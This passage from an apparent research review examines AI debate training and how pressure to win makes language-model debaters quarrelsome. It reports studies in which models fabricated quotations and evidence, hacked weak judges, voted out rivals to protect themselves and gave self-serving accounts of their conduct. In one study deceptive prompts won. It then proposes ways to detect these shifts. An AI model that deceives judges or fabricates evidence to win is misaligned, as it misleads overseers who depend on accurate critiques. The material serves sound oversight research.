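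What the critic learned also remains in the model after its text is discarded. The DeepMind proposer and critic share one set of weights, so the model that writes the deployed answers was also rewarded for inventing quotations. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards partly because they fear that a model rewarded for misbehaviour on one task may come to believe that the ends justify the means on others. That concern applies as much to a critic that wins by lying as to a coding agent that tampers with its tests. Neither team measured whether its debaters had become less honest outside the debates.

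## Other kinds of pressure to win: instructions, selection and preference training

Even without reinforcement learning, developers can pressure debaters to win. They can tell a model that it must win, keep whichever of its drafts a judge finds most convincing, or train it to favour speeches that persuaded the judge over those that did not. Researchers have tried all three, and their results seem to conflict. Some debaters boasted, belittled each other and made up evidence, while others began to quote more of the text they were arguing about.

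### Telling models that the loser will be removed

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) put four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) into a group discussion. In each round, every model read all the earlier proposals, then all four wrote new ones at the same time. None had to defend an assigned answer. In the competitive version, the researchers told each model that the task was its first priority, but that the discussion was also a zero-sum game with one winner and the loser would "be removed from the platform". The standard version had no such threat.

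The models worked on three tasks. For BrowseComp-Plus, they answered hard search questions, each with one correct answer. For Researchy Questions, they wrote research proposals on open-ended topics, and for the persuasion task, they wrote short essays defending a position on a social issue. Another language model then scored each text from 0 to 4 on boasting, inflammatory tone, aggressiveness towards the other models, and flattery. The over-competition score is the average of these four scores.

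In the table, factuality measures how well web searches support a text's claims. Topic shift is the share of cases in which successive answers moved steadily away from the topic.

| Task (four models) | Measure | Standard debate | With the threat | With the threat and a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion essays | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
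| | Topic shift | 14.7% | 80.7% | 9.1% |
| Research proposals | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| | Topic shift | 25.4% | 17.5% | 5.4% |
| Search questions | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | Topic shift | 14.7% | 30.0% | 0% |

In the persuasion essays, the threat raised boasting from 0.50 to 1.80, inflammatory tone from 0.24 to 1.62 and aggressiveness from 0.14 to 1.17, while flattery fell slightly. In the research proposals, aggressiveness rose from 0.06 to 1.59 but topic shift fell, which shows that a debater can attack its rivals without changing the subject.

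The aggressiveness score doesn't cleanly separate quarrelling from forceful argument. Under the scoring instructions, a text counts as aggressive if it treats an opponent's ideas as incomplete or inferior, which a fair critic often has to do. In one passage about surveillance, a model combined an insult with an argument, as Turner's speech on the sales tax did. It dismissed its rivals' plans as "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric", but it also made the reasonable objection that one rival's tax scheme would fail if companies moved to places with other rules.

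The threat had much less effect on the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that models have more room to compete when there is no correct answer to converge on. The kind of writing may matter just as much. An essay in favour of selling cultured meat invites emotional appeals, such as the claim that our children will never forgive us, but an answer to a factual question does not. Answers to the search questions scored zero for inflammatory tone with or without the threat. The tasks differed both in whether they had a definite answer and in what the models had to write, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

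A fair judge, which scored the proposals after every round and pointed out their weaknesses, reduced the over-competition score on all three tasks. On the research proposals, it nearly eliminated aggressiveness, which fell from 1.59 to 0.18, but boasting fell only from 2.62 to 1.76. The judge also gave the models advice about the task, so the improvement may have come from the advice rather than from fair assessment.

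With the fair judge present, discussion was calmer, but accuracy on the search questions halved. Ma and colleagues think the judge may have discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches require. The judge scored answers partly on how confident they sounded, which could also have steered the group towards a confident wrong answer.

Another experiment used a biased judge that praised one model whatever it wrote. Flattery rose sharply, especially from Gemini, Grok and Claude, while aggressiveness and inflammatory tone fell. The models adapted to their judge, in this case by becoming more agreeable.

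In another version, the models voted one another out. On the essay task, the average score for expressing a desire to win rose from 0.05 in the first round of voting to 0.80 in the third, and the score for voting against a rival to protect oneself rose from 0.08 to 0.42. But the later averages cover fewer models, so the increases may partly reflect which ones were left.

### Competition, consensus and collaboration

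Chen and colleagues also relied on instructions, but compared three kinds of debate. Their debaters had to decide whether a GPT-4 response contained an error. The responses came from ReaLMistake, a benchmark that covers writing maths problems to a specification, checking facts against evidence and deciding whether a question is answerable.

Besides the competitive and collaborative debates, the researchers ran consensus-seeking ones, in which the models revised their answers towards agreement. The collaborative debaters still defended opposite verdicts, but the researchers told them to test both sides' claims.

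Chen and colleagues rated the transcripts and found that the main faults in the competitive debates were fabricated evidence and overconfidence. A debater might misread the task's requirements in its own favour, or insist that a response was "fundamentally flawed" when it was not. In the consensus-seeking debates, the main fault was redundancy, with the models repeating each other almost word for word. The collaborative debates had less of all three faults, although some overconfident claims remained.

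The consensus-seeking debates weren't quarrelsome, but when a strong model debated a weaker one, it gave up its own correct verdict to reach agreement. Baumtrog would call this the vice of never sticking to a position. The collaborative debaters disagreed without fabricating much, which supports the view that opposition alone does not make a quarrel.

Chen and colleagues scored the judge's verdicts with F2, a measure that runs from 0 to 100 and gives more weight to catching errors than to avoiding false alarms. The table shows the average scores for debates between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. These models scored 82.2 and 81.7 on their own.

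| Kind of debate | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Llama as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 57.3 | 80.2 |
| Consensus-seeking | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| Collaborative | 86.3 | 86.3 |

About 62% of the responses contain an error, so a judge that flagged every response would catch them all and score about 89, higher than any of the debates scored. Competitive debate lowered the score mainly because the judge missed more errors. The scores therefore don't show whether collaboration informed the judge better or only made it more likely to report an error.

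Here, the competition benefited the debater who denied that a flawed response was flawed. Judges sided with that debater more often, and so missed errors. In the reinforcement-learning runs, by contrast, critics talked judges into rejecting correct answers. Pressure to win can distort a verdict in either direction, depending on which side can more easily mislead the judge.

The collaborative debaters also had to support claims with quotations that a program checked, state their confidence and name a possible weakness in their own argument. To test whether these requirements explained the advantage, Chen and colleagues removed all three, and the score fell only to 85.6. They compare this with 57.3 for competitive debate, a difference of about 28 points. But the full version's scores in this test match those from the debates that Llama judged, which suggests that Llama was the judge here too.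 Competitive debate scored 80.2 with Llama, and compared with that score, the advantage of the collaborative instructions is only about five points.

Another experiment suggests that longer competitive debates can be less accurate even when each question has a definite answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with one correct answer each, two small models in competitive debate got 88% right with a budget of four model calls, 47% with eight and 56% with 16. The collaborative version stayed at around 90%.

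When both debaters were copies of GPT-4o-mini, even the collaborative debates scored below the model working alone. This is a concern for debate training, which usually relies on self-play.

### Keeping the arguments that win

A model that is only told to win has to guess which arguments will succeed. Selection uses the judge's actual preferences. In 2024, Khan's team had debaters write several versions of an argument and kept the most persuasive one, a method called best-of-N sampling. The debates were about short stories that the judge could not read. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because selection helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. However, the trend was unclear for debaters at the level of GPT-4. Kenton's team reported similar results for reading comprehension that year but could not reproduce them on other kinds of task.

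Khan's team also tested lone persuaders, which argue for an assigned answer without an opponent. The judge became less accurate as the persuaders improved. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who worked on a follow-up study, said the judge had agreed with the lone persuader about 90% of the time. If persuaders defend the wrong answer half the time, a judge that almost always agrees with them can do little better than guess. Debate therefore looked better by comparison partly because the judge agreed so readily with lone persuaders.

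Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) uses the same method to preview the effects of reinforcement learning with less compute. The debaters were Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the judges were weaker open-weight models. The tasks included programming problems and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Researchers can sample more drafts for only one role to see whether a change comes from a better proposer or a better critic. Choosing the best of ten drafts improved accuracy by 20–40%, and in some cases it was enough to produce judge hacking. That finding alone does not show that the debates became quarrels.

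Best-of-N sampling also limits how much quarrelling can spread. Suppose 2% of a critic's drafts are quarrelsome. Ten independent drafts will include at least one quarrelsome draft about 18% of the time, so choosing the best of ten can't raise the quarrelsome share above about 18%, even if such drafts always win. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. In the earlier worked example, the same 2% grew to more than half, although quarrelsome critiques won only 70% of the time. Little quarrelling in a best-of-ten test is therefore weak evidence that a long training run will produce equally little.

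Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, selected prompts instead of drafts. They wrote 35 short debating strategies in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Copies of one model, each following a different strategy, then debated questions about short stories before a judge that could not see the stories. After each tournament, the researchers discarded the worse half of each family, and a language model wrote variations on the survivors. They repeated this for 20 generations without changing the model's weights.

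Reedi and colleagues ran the process with two different goals. Under the persuasion goal, a strategy's rating rose when it won debates. Under the truth goal, two strategies shared a rating that rose when the judge chose the correct answer. They compared each group's accuracy on the questions used for selection with its accuracy on new questions. The drop in accuracy on new questions was smaller under the persuasion goal in 10 of 12 conditions, by as much as 13.94 percentage points, and accuracy on those questions was often as good as under the truth goal or better.

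This is weaker evidence for competition than it seems. Nine of the 12 conditions used ten questions or fewer, and a strategy selected for getting three questions right will naturally do worse on three others. Each persuasive strategy also earned its own rating, while each truthful one shared a rating with a partner, which makes it harder to tell which truthful strategies to keep.

In the run that Reedi and colleagues show in detail, the rational strategies improved fastest and led for most of the 20 generations. The deceptive strategies, whose starting prompts included "You invent data" and "You lie", overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues accept that persuasion should not be the only goal, since it can encourage deception.

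The experiment could not show whether deception would have taken over, because selection took place within each family and no family could die out. It also could not show whether quarrelling wins debates, because the prompt "You use aggressive behavior" belonged to a family of deliberately bad strategies. The researchers removed the best performers from this family in every generation to keep a weak group for comparison, so an aggressive strategy that started winning would have been among the first removed.

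### Training on the speeches that persuaded

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) changed the model's weights. They first trained a small Llama model to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then wrote pairs of speeches for the same side of the same debate, and the researchers trained it to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. This is preference training, done here with a modified form of direct preference optimisation.

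The debates were again about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Each debater gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech in response. The earlier judge had been gullible, so Arnesen and colleagues trained the new one, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts until its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right. They also trained models to argue without an opponent, for comparison.

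Training made the debaters better at winning. The initial model would have beaten an average debater from the study 31% of the time, and the fully trained one 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although nobody had rewarded the debaters for accuracy. Training also made the lone persuaders more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate when listening to them.

Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the initial model did. The lone persuaders quoted 70% less, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated their first. The debaters' win rates with the judge they trained with also closely tracked their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the persuaders was 0.51, which suggests that they had learned more tricks that worked only on their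 training judge.

More quotation makes an argument more informative but does not guarantee that it is fair. In one debate, two copies of the trained model argued about why a family was travelling. One said that they were missionaries and claimed that the story explicitly supported this, but its quotation was only about building a community and having babies. The other said that they wanted to make money, and cited the grandfather's complaint that a certain model of vehicle was never any good. Both quotations were genuine, but neither supported its debater's claim very well. Each debater also accused the other of misinterpretation. The accusation was relevant because the debate depended on what the passages meant, but a debater could make it against almost any quotation.

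The debaters' replies seem to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time when it read speeches by two lone persuaders side by side, neither of whom had seen the other's argument. Debates with one speech per side, which left no chance to reply, worked as well as longer ones. Most of the benefit apparently came from letting the judge compare the evidence for both answers. An opponent may still have mattered during training, because an unsupported claim looks weaker next to a rival's quotation.

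Arnesen and colleagues set up their training to push lone persuaders harder than debaters. This complicates the comparison between the two, because the stronger push could explain some of the persuaders' repetition. Their method takes into account how much more convincing one speech was than another. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of the better speech over the worse one by exp(γd/β), where d is the difference in the judge's confidence, β is the hold from the earlier formula, and γ is a constant that the researchers choose. They set β to 0.5 for both groups, but set γ to 7 for debaters and 10 for persuaders. If one speech earned 0.2 more confidence than another, its odds would rise about 16-fold for a debater and 55-fold for a persuader, though actual training may stop well short of these figures.

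### Why the results differ

| Debaters | Pressure | What the judge could use | Change in the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues' models | A threat in the prompt | The proposals | More boasting and aggressiveness, mainly on open-ended tasks |
| Chen and colleagues' competitive debaters | An instruction to win | The disputed response and the debate | More fabrication and overconfidence than in collaborative debates |
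| Reedi and colleagues' prompts | 20 generations of selection | The debate, without the story | Deceptive prompts led at the end of one run |
| Arnesen and colleagues' debaters | Preference training | The debate, with quotations from the story | Nearly twice as much quotation |
| Arnesen and colleagues' lone persuaders | Preference training | One side's speeches, with quotations | Less quotation and more repetition |

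Distinguishing instructions from training resolves part of the disagreement. Ma and colleagues told their models to fear elimination, but no training rewarded those models for boasting. Their behaviour shows what models tend to do when instructions put them in a contest. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters were trained, and they changed according to what persuaded a particular judge. It's quite possible that models expect boasting to work but that quoting works better.

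Instructions can still influence training, because training starts from what the model already does under its prompt. A prompt that stresses winning may make quarrelsome arguments more common from the start, so there are more of them for training to reward if they sway the judge.

Checkable quotations probably account for much of the good behaviour in Arnesen and colleagues' study. Their judge couldn't read the story, so debaters could help their own case by quoting passages from it. Quotations seem to matter less when the judge already has the material. Chen and colleagues' judge could read the disputed response itself, and when they stopped checking quotations in their collaborative debates, the score fell by only about 0.1. Quotations also don't help if the judge won't check them. The weakened DeepMind judge, for example, believed invented ones.

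A debate can be unfair even when opponents can reply to each other, as Ma and colleagues' models and Chen and colleagues' competitive debaters could after every round. The judge matters more clearly, since changing the judge made a large difference to Chen and colleagues' competitive scores, although the change also swapped the debaters' positions. A definite answer helps only if the judge can recognise it, which would explain why competitive debate could fail on school maths.

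The amount of pressure matters too, but these studies don't measure it on a common scale, and twenty rounds of choosing prompts can't be converted into a number of weight updates. Within single runs, problems sometimes appeared late. The deceptive prompts took the lead only after 18 generations, and the long Qwen debates went wrong only after an early stretch of training. A short experiment could end while the debaters are still improving their evidence, before they find the judge's weaknesses.

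None of these studies changes only whether one debater's gain is the other's loss while keeping the model, judge, questions and amount of training fixed. Reedi and colleagues came closest, but their truth goal also changed how strategies earned credit. *When does debate help a weak judge?* acknowledges that its debates were collaborative. It proposes testing zero-sum and partly cooperative rewards under optimisation pressure, but warns that this could be expensive.

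## Which signs in a transcript show the shift

Researchers have judged AI debaters by their boasting, quotations, win rates and invented errors, so results from different experiments are hard to compare. To tell whether a critic quarrels more late in training than early on, researchers need signs they can count in both sets of transcripts. The theory of dialogue helps because it sets out each party's obligations to the other. A debater that stops meeting those obligations is no longer arguing fairly, even if it sounds polite.

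### Eight signs and how to measure them

Each sign in the table is a way of failing the obligations of a persuasion dialogue.

| Sign of a quarrel | Why it matters | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Few concessions to correct points | A fair debater grants what the other side has shown | Share of the opponent's correct points that the debater grants |
| No retraction after refutation | A debater shouldn't keep a commitment it can't defend | Share of refuted claims that it withdraws or repairs |
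| Replies that miss the objection | A debater owes a reason for the claim under challenge | Share of objections that get a reply on the same point |
| Drift from the question | Relevant moves bring the dialogue closer to its goal | Fall in similarity between the debater's texts and the question |
| Remarks about the opponent | They seldom bear on whether the answer is right | Share of sentences about the opponent instead of the argument |
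| Invented or distorted quotations | They give the opponent commitments it never made | Share of quotations that don't appear in the quoted text |
| Certainty without added reasons | Confidence gives the judge nothing to check | Rises in confidence that come with no new reason |
| Reversal without new grounds | A debater that takes back a concession should explain why | Number of reversals that follow no new argument |

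A concession counts in a debater's favour only if the point conceded is correct. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a debate on a competition mathematics problem in which more of the models switched to the wrong answer after arguing, which came with longer reasoning. Counting concessions without checking whether they were correct would make those models look open-minded.

A reply can answer an objection more or less fully. *Learning from Self-Debate* used a model to rate critiques on whether they identified the conflict, how correct and specific they were, and how well they engaged with the other side. The paper's training method raised all four scores for a small Qwen model. On one set of competition problems, specificity rose from 0.625 to 0.935, while correctness rose only from 0.970 to 1.115. A critic can apparently learn to be specific faster than it learns to be correct, so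 researchers should score the two separately.

A program can check quotations by searching for them in the original text. The search has to ignore differences in spacing and notation, or it will flag accurately copied formulas as fabricated. This check doesn't show whether a genuine quotation supports the claim attached to it, which was the problem in the missionaries example from Arnesen and colleagues' debates.

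Confidence alone is a poor sign of the shift. In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026), two open-weight models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, answered 10,112 questions about cause and effect and argued whenever they disagreed. They were generally as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and they didn't become less confident when defending an answer against criticism. The first speaker was instructed to be confident, which may explain part of this. The models were also more likely to give way to a confident opponent, so a debater could gain by sounding surer without having learned anything. The table therefore counts a rise in confidence only when it comes without a new reason.

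### Logging the moves

Several of these signs become easy to count once every sentence in a debate has a label. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that labels each sentence and keeps a commitment store for each speaker. The platform follows a formal system by Prakken, the logician whose airbag example Walton adapted.

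| Move | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's commitments | Usual replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Asserts something | Adds it | Why, concede, question or an opposing claim |
| Why | Asks for a reason | None | Since, a supporting claim or retract |
| Since | Gives a reason for a claim under challenge | Adds the reason | Why, concede or question, directed at the reason |
| Concede | Accepts the other side's point | Adds the point | None |
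| Retract | Withdraws an earlier claim | Removes it | None |
| Question | Asks for the other side's view | None | A claim either way, or retract |

With such a log, a researcher can find unanswered challenges by looking for any *why* that is not followed by a *since*, *claim* or *retract*. A *claim* that is already in the speaker's store is a repetition. If the other side has meanwhile given a reason against it that the speaker has not addressed, the speaker has ignored a reply. If a critic concedes a point and later claims the opposite with no *retract* in between, the critic's store contains a contradiction, which a program can detect without understanding the subject.

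The log is useful only if its moves are labelled correctly. Robinson and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium on 60 sentences, ten for each move, and the models labelled about two thirds of them correctly. If errors are independent, a measure that needs two correct labels, such as those for a challenge and its answer, will have both less than half the time. The models mostly confused *why* with *question*. Newer models may well do better.

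The labelling rules have faults that better models wouldn't fix. The instructions class every attack as a *claim*, so an accusation of dishonesty gets the same label as a report of an arithmetic error. They also class any sentence containing the word "why" as a *why*, or request for reasons, so "this is why the proof fails" would be mislabelled.

A reader can miss a shift even when the move is labelled correctly. Macagno discusses an example from Walton and Krabbe in which a wife offers to cook if her husband washes the dishes, and he answers, "Why should I?" His reply would be logged as an ordinary request for a reason, but she was negotiating a division of chores, and he treats her offer as a thesis she has to prove.

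A question can also imply a claim. Walton uses the term "dark-side commitments" for propositions that speakers take for granted, as in the question "Have you stopped abusing your spouse?" A critic that asks why the proposer concealed a missing case implies both that a case is missing and that the proposer knew. Neither claim appears in the log, so the proposer seems to have nothing to rebut.

### Measuring drift from the question

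Ma and colleagues measure topic shift by turning texts into vectors, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Let q be the vector for the question and aᵣ the vector for a debater's text in round r. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

sᵣ = cos(aᵣ, q) = (aᵣ · q) / (|aᵣ| |q|).

The researchers then calculate the correlation between sᵣ and r, which is negative if similarity falls steadily from round to round. They report a shift when the correlation is negative and its p-value is below 0.05. The topic-shift score is the share of cases that meet this condition.

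As printed, the formula checks only the p-value, not the sign of the correlation, so it would also count a debater that moved steadily closer to the question. The test also has little power in short debates. To reach the threshold, the correlation has to be below about −0.88 with five rounds and below −0.99 with three.

Vector similarity also measures the wrong kind of relevance for this purpose. Macagno explains Walton's distinction between sharing a subject and helping to prove something, using the sentences "Bob ate two bananas" and "Bananas are yellow." Both are about bananas, but neither supports the other. A critic that invents an error in a proof stays close to the question's vocabulary, but one that narrows the dispute to a single line of algebra, as Irving and colleagues designed debate to do, may move far from it. Ma and colleagues describe topic shift as a narrow focus on specific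 points, which could also describe an excellent critique.

Topic shift also doesn't track the other signs closely. When Ma and colleagues increased the group from four models to ten on the search questions, topic shift under the threat rose from 30% to 58%, while the over-competition score fell from 0.19 to 0.11. Topic shift is therefore most useful as a reason to read a transcript.

### Using a model as the rater

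Some signs, such as remarks about the opponent, need a reader who can interpret tone. Ma and colleagues used a model for this. For every score above zero, the model had to quote the sentence that best showed the behaviour, so a person can read the sentence and disagree with the score.

The scores depend on the definitions, and Ma and colleagues' definition of aggressiveness also includes fair criticism. Researchers could avoid this by checking whether each turn criticises the opponent or the argument, and whether the criticism is true.

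Anyone looking for the shift should score each turn separately. A single score for a whole transcript can show that a debate was hostile, but not whether the hostility came at the start, after a good objection or in reply to an insult.

Asking the debaters is even less reliable. Ma and colleagues gave each model the record of a finished debate and asked about its conduct, once after telling it that it had won and once after telling it that it had lost. When o3 was told it had won, it blamed itself for competing too hard in 61% of cases and the rules in 7%. When it was told it had lost, it blamed itself in 14% and the rules in 86%. Claude Opus 4, by contrast, blamed itself far more often when told it had lost. The models' accounts of their behaviour changed with the announced result, so they are poor evidence of what happened in the debate.

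### Does the critique depend on whether the answer is right?

Each of the eight signs can mislead, so researchers need a test that doesn't rely on tone or on any single move. The best candidate is whether the critic responds differently to correct and incorrect solutions. A fair critic will, because it responds to their merits, while a critic that has learned only to get solutions rejected has no reason to.

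In an invented example, researchers give 100 correct and 100 wrong solutions to a critic from early in training and to one from late in training, then count how often each critic concedes that a solution is correct.

| | Early critic | Late critic |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions on 100 correct solutions | 70 | 5 |
| Concessions on 100 wrong solutions | 20 | 4 |
| Chance that the answer is right after a concession | 78% | 56% |
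| Chance that the answer is right after an objection | 27% | 50% |
| Information in the concession | 0.19 bits | 0.0004 bits |

The last row measures how much a reader learns about the answer from the critic's verdict. If the chance that an answer is right is p, the reader's uncertainty in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Before reading the critique, the reader knows only that half the solutions are correct, so the uncertainty is one bit, as for a coin toss. The early critic concedes 90 times, and 70 of those solutions are correct. A concession therefore raises p, the probability that the solution is correct, to 0.78 and reduces the uncertainty to 0.76 bits. The critic objects 110 times, and 30 of those solutions are correct, so an objection lowers p to 0.27 and leaves 0.85 bits. Weighted by how often each verdict occurs, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.81 bits, so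 the critic has removed 0.19 bits.

The late critic's verdict provides 0.0004 bits of information, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a sample of this size, even a critic that conceded at random would appear to provide about 0.004 bits, because chance alone makes the two counts differ a little.

This quantity is called mutual information. Chen and colleagues' theory of debate uses a version of it, I(Y; M | X₀), where Y is the true answer, M is the debaters' messages and X₀ is what the judge has before the debate. It is zero in a babbling equilibrium. The invented example leaves out X₀, so it measures how much someone who hasn't examined the solution learns from the verdict. A judge that can check the solution without the debaters' help might learn less.

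Kenton and colleagues observed that critics often conceded early in training and rarely did so later, but a low rate of concession can mean different things, so the test needs both counts. The late critic in the example concedes on 4.5% of all solutions. Another critic might have the same rate by conceding on nine correct solutions and no wrong ones, but its concessions would carry about 0.05 bits of information, over a hundred times as much as the late critic's. The reader could rely on those concessions, even though they are rare.

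Researchers should also report the counts themselves, because mutual information doesn't show whether a critic concedes more often on correct solutions or on wrong ones. A critic that conceded on 20 correct solutions and 70 wrong ones would also score 0.19 bits, although its concessions would mislead anyone who trusted them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses a related measure, macro-F1, that does distinguish these cases. It averages how well the critic identified correct solutions and how well it identified wrong ones. The paper's critic chose to agree or disagree with the proposer before any speeches, so nobody had to infer its position from its prose. On macro-F1, the early critic in the example would score 0.75 and the late one 0.38.

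A critic that never concedes can still be informative. Suppose it objects to everything, but names a particular step as faulty in 80 of the wrong solutions and 30 of the correct ones. Knowing whether the objection names a step gives the reader 0.19 bits, as much as the early critic's concessions did. The information is now in the content of the objection rather than the verdict. If the concession count is near zero, researchers should repeat the test with other features of the critique before concluding that the critique is uninformative.

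### Why the solutions must be frozen

Both critics in the example see the same 200 solutions because, in self-play, the proposer changes along with the critic, and this alone can shift the measures. Suppose the early critic keeps conceding on 70% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. If the proposer improves from 50% to 90% correct solutions, the critic's overall rate of concession rises from 45% to 65%, and the information in its concessions falls from 0.19 to 0.07 bits. The critic would look fairer by the first measure and less informative by the second, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

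If correct solutions tend to be shorter than wrong ones, a critic that objects to any long solution will seem to respond to correctness. Researchers can reduce this confusion by choosing, for each problem, one correct and one wrong solution of similar length and style.

A drawback of a frozen set is that its errors come from one stage of training, and a late critic may have practised on quite different ones. Testing critics on a second set, taken from a late proposer, would show whether the result depends on the kind of error.

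The test also can't show whether a critic attacks a correct solution because it is unwilling to concede or because it misjudges the solution. To check, researchers can ask the same checkpoint, outside the debate and with nothing to win, whether each solution is correct. If it answers well there but its critiques treat right and wrong solutions alike, it isn't using that ability in the debate. If it can't tell in either setting, it may need to learn more mathematics before anyone can judge its fairness.

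All of this requires known answers. For tasks without an answer key, developers could insert errors into work that experts have approved and see how the critic handles them, though planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

### A short transcript, annotated

The following debate is also invented. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5, and the correct answer is 60.

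| Turn | What the debater writes | Moves | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The proposer answers 60. It counts 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, then subtracts 10. | Claim | The proposer is now committed to the answer and to each count. |
| 2 | The critic asks why it subtracts 10. | Why | The solution didn't explain this step, so the challenge is fair. |
| 3 | The proposer says that 10, 20 and so on up to 100 are on both lists. | Since | The reply answers the challenge. |
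| 4 | The critic accepts this and asks why there are 20 multiples of 5. | Concede, why | The critic grants a correct point and tests another. It is persistent but not quarrelsome. |
| 5 | The proposer says that they run from 5 × 1 to 5 × 20. | Since | The critic should now concede or find a different fault. |
| 6 | The critic says that nobody has justified the 20. It quotes the proposer as subtracting 10 "for convenience", accuses it of hiding a mistake and calls 60 DEFINITELY WRONG. | Claim, four times | The critic ignores turn 5, invents a quotation, attacks the proposer and adds certainty without a reason. |

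The shift comes at turn 6. Until then, each of the critic's moves depended on the proposer's last reply, but turn 6 would read the same if turn 5 had never happened. The critic also goes back on its turn 4 concession by suggesting that the subtraction was arbitrary.

Finding all of this would take more than one tool. A move log would show that the critic repeated its complaint about the 20 after getting an answer. A text search would catch the false quotation. A model rater would flag the accusation and the capitals. The topic-shift formula would probably find nothing, because turn 6 is still about the same numbers.

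Researchers could then apply the dependence test to this problem by giving the critic a solution that omits the subtraction and gives 70. A fair critic would say that the solution counts 10, 20 and the other shared multiples twice. If the critic again complains about the 20 and accuses the proposer of hiding something, its objection does not depend on whether the answer is right.

Suppose the critic had instead used turn 6 to thank the proposer for its careful work and say that, regrettably, the judge could not accept 60 because the 20 was still unsupported. That version would have no accusation, capitals or false quotation, but it would ignore turn 5 just as completely.

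### What research on human disputes adds

*Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) looked for early signs of trouble in civil conversations that later broke down. Its data included discussions between Wikipedia editors, some of which ended in personal attacks. It studied politeness, which can soften a message and help both sides save face, and the phrases people use to begin particular kinds of exchange, such as coordinating work or checking facts.

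*Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) treats derailment as something that develops over a conversation, and its model updates its forecast as new comments arrive. This approach fits Walton's idea of a gradual shift better than searching for offensive sentences does.

In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) tested how well nine volunteers could predict a quarrel from its early stages. The discussions came from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people dispute one another's opinions. The volunteers saw one comment at a time and could either reveal the next or raise an alarm. Half of the conversations ended in a personal attack, and the volunteers had to raise the alarm before the attack appeared.

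In their second round, the volunteers were about as accurate overall as the best forecasting model, but they raised false alarms on only 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for the model. Their caution also meant that they caught only 55.6% of the attacks in time.

On average, the volunteers raised the alarm at a lower level of tension than the model did, as measured by the model's own estimates, but they were better at recognising tension that would pass. Tension fell immediately after 61% of the model's alarms, but after only 24% of the volunteers'. Kim and colleagues therefore added a step in which the system simulates possible next comments and waits if the conversation could plausibly recover. This reduced false alarms without making the forecasts less accurate overall.

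It also helps to read later turns before judging an AI debate. A harsh turn followed by a return to the argument is a lapse, while several turns that ignore the other side's reasons are better evidence of a shift. If the transcript ends with the critic's turn, as the invented one does, researchers can let the proposer reply and run the critic again to see how it responds.

The accuracy figures don't carry over to AI debates, because Kim and colleagues predicted breaches of a forum's rule against rudeness, and a critic can claim an arithmetic error that isn't there without being rude.

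### False alarms and misses

Blunt wording often accompanies a sound objection. One of Vamosi's questions concerned students at elite institutions, where talent and hard work had a correlation of −0.66. DeepSeek-R1 concluded that talent affects how hard these students work. Qwen3 replied that DeepSeek-R1 was "conflating correlation with causation" and explained the mistake. Talent and effort both help people get in, so among those admitted, students with less of one tend to have more of the other. DeepSeek-R1 agreed and changed its answer. A rater looking for remarks about the opponent might object to Qwen3's opening words, but Qwen3 used them to name an error that it went on to prove.

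Automatic measures of sentiment make this mistake on a larger scale, because it is hard to point out errors in cheerful language. Vamosi ran the debates through VADER, a program that scores how positive or negative a text is. Qwen3 averaged −0.239 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.015, close to neutral. Vamosi attributes the difference to Qwen3's more direct criticism and doesn't consider its replies unkind.

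Qwen3 was also the better debater. It was more accurate before the debates began and better at defending its correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 often barely replied. 22.6% of its debate responses were no longer than 100 characters, and some were just "yes" or "no". A sentiment score would still rate DeepSeek-R1 higher, even though it was failing to answer objections.

The opposite error is to miss bad arguments because they are courteous and fluent. Robinson and colleagues ran 192 debates on British politics involving 13 students and nine versions of three language models. They showed excerpts to more than 3,000 people and asked which speaker was more persuasive. The nine model versions took the top nine places. When the researchers ranked the same debaters by who won under the formal rules, a student came first and the version that people had found most persuasive came thirteenth.

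This shows that sounding persuasive is different from winning formally, but not that the formal winners argued better. A debater wins on this platform when its opponent concedes the main claim or retracts its own, and each model decides for itself whether it has done so. A debater that never gives way therefore cannot lose, so a formal win could be a sign of the stubbornness that marks a quarrel.

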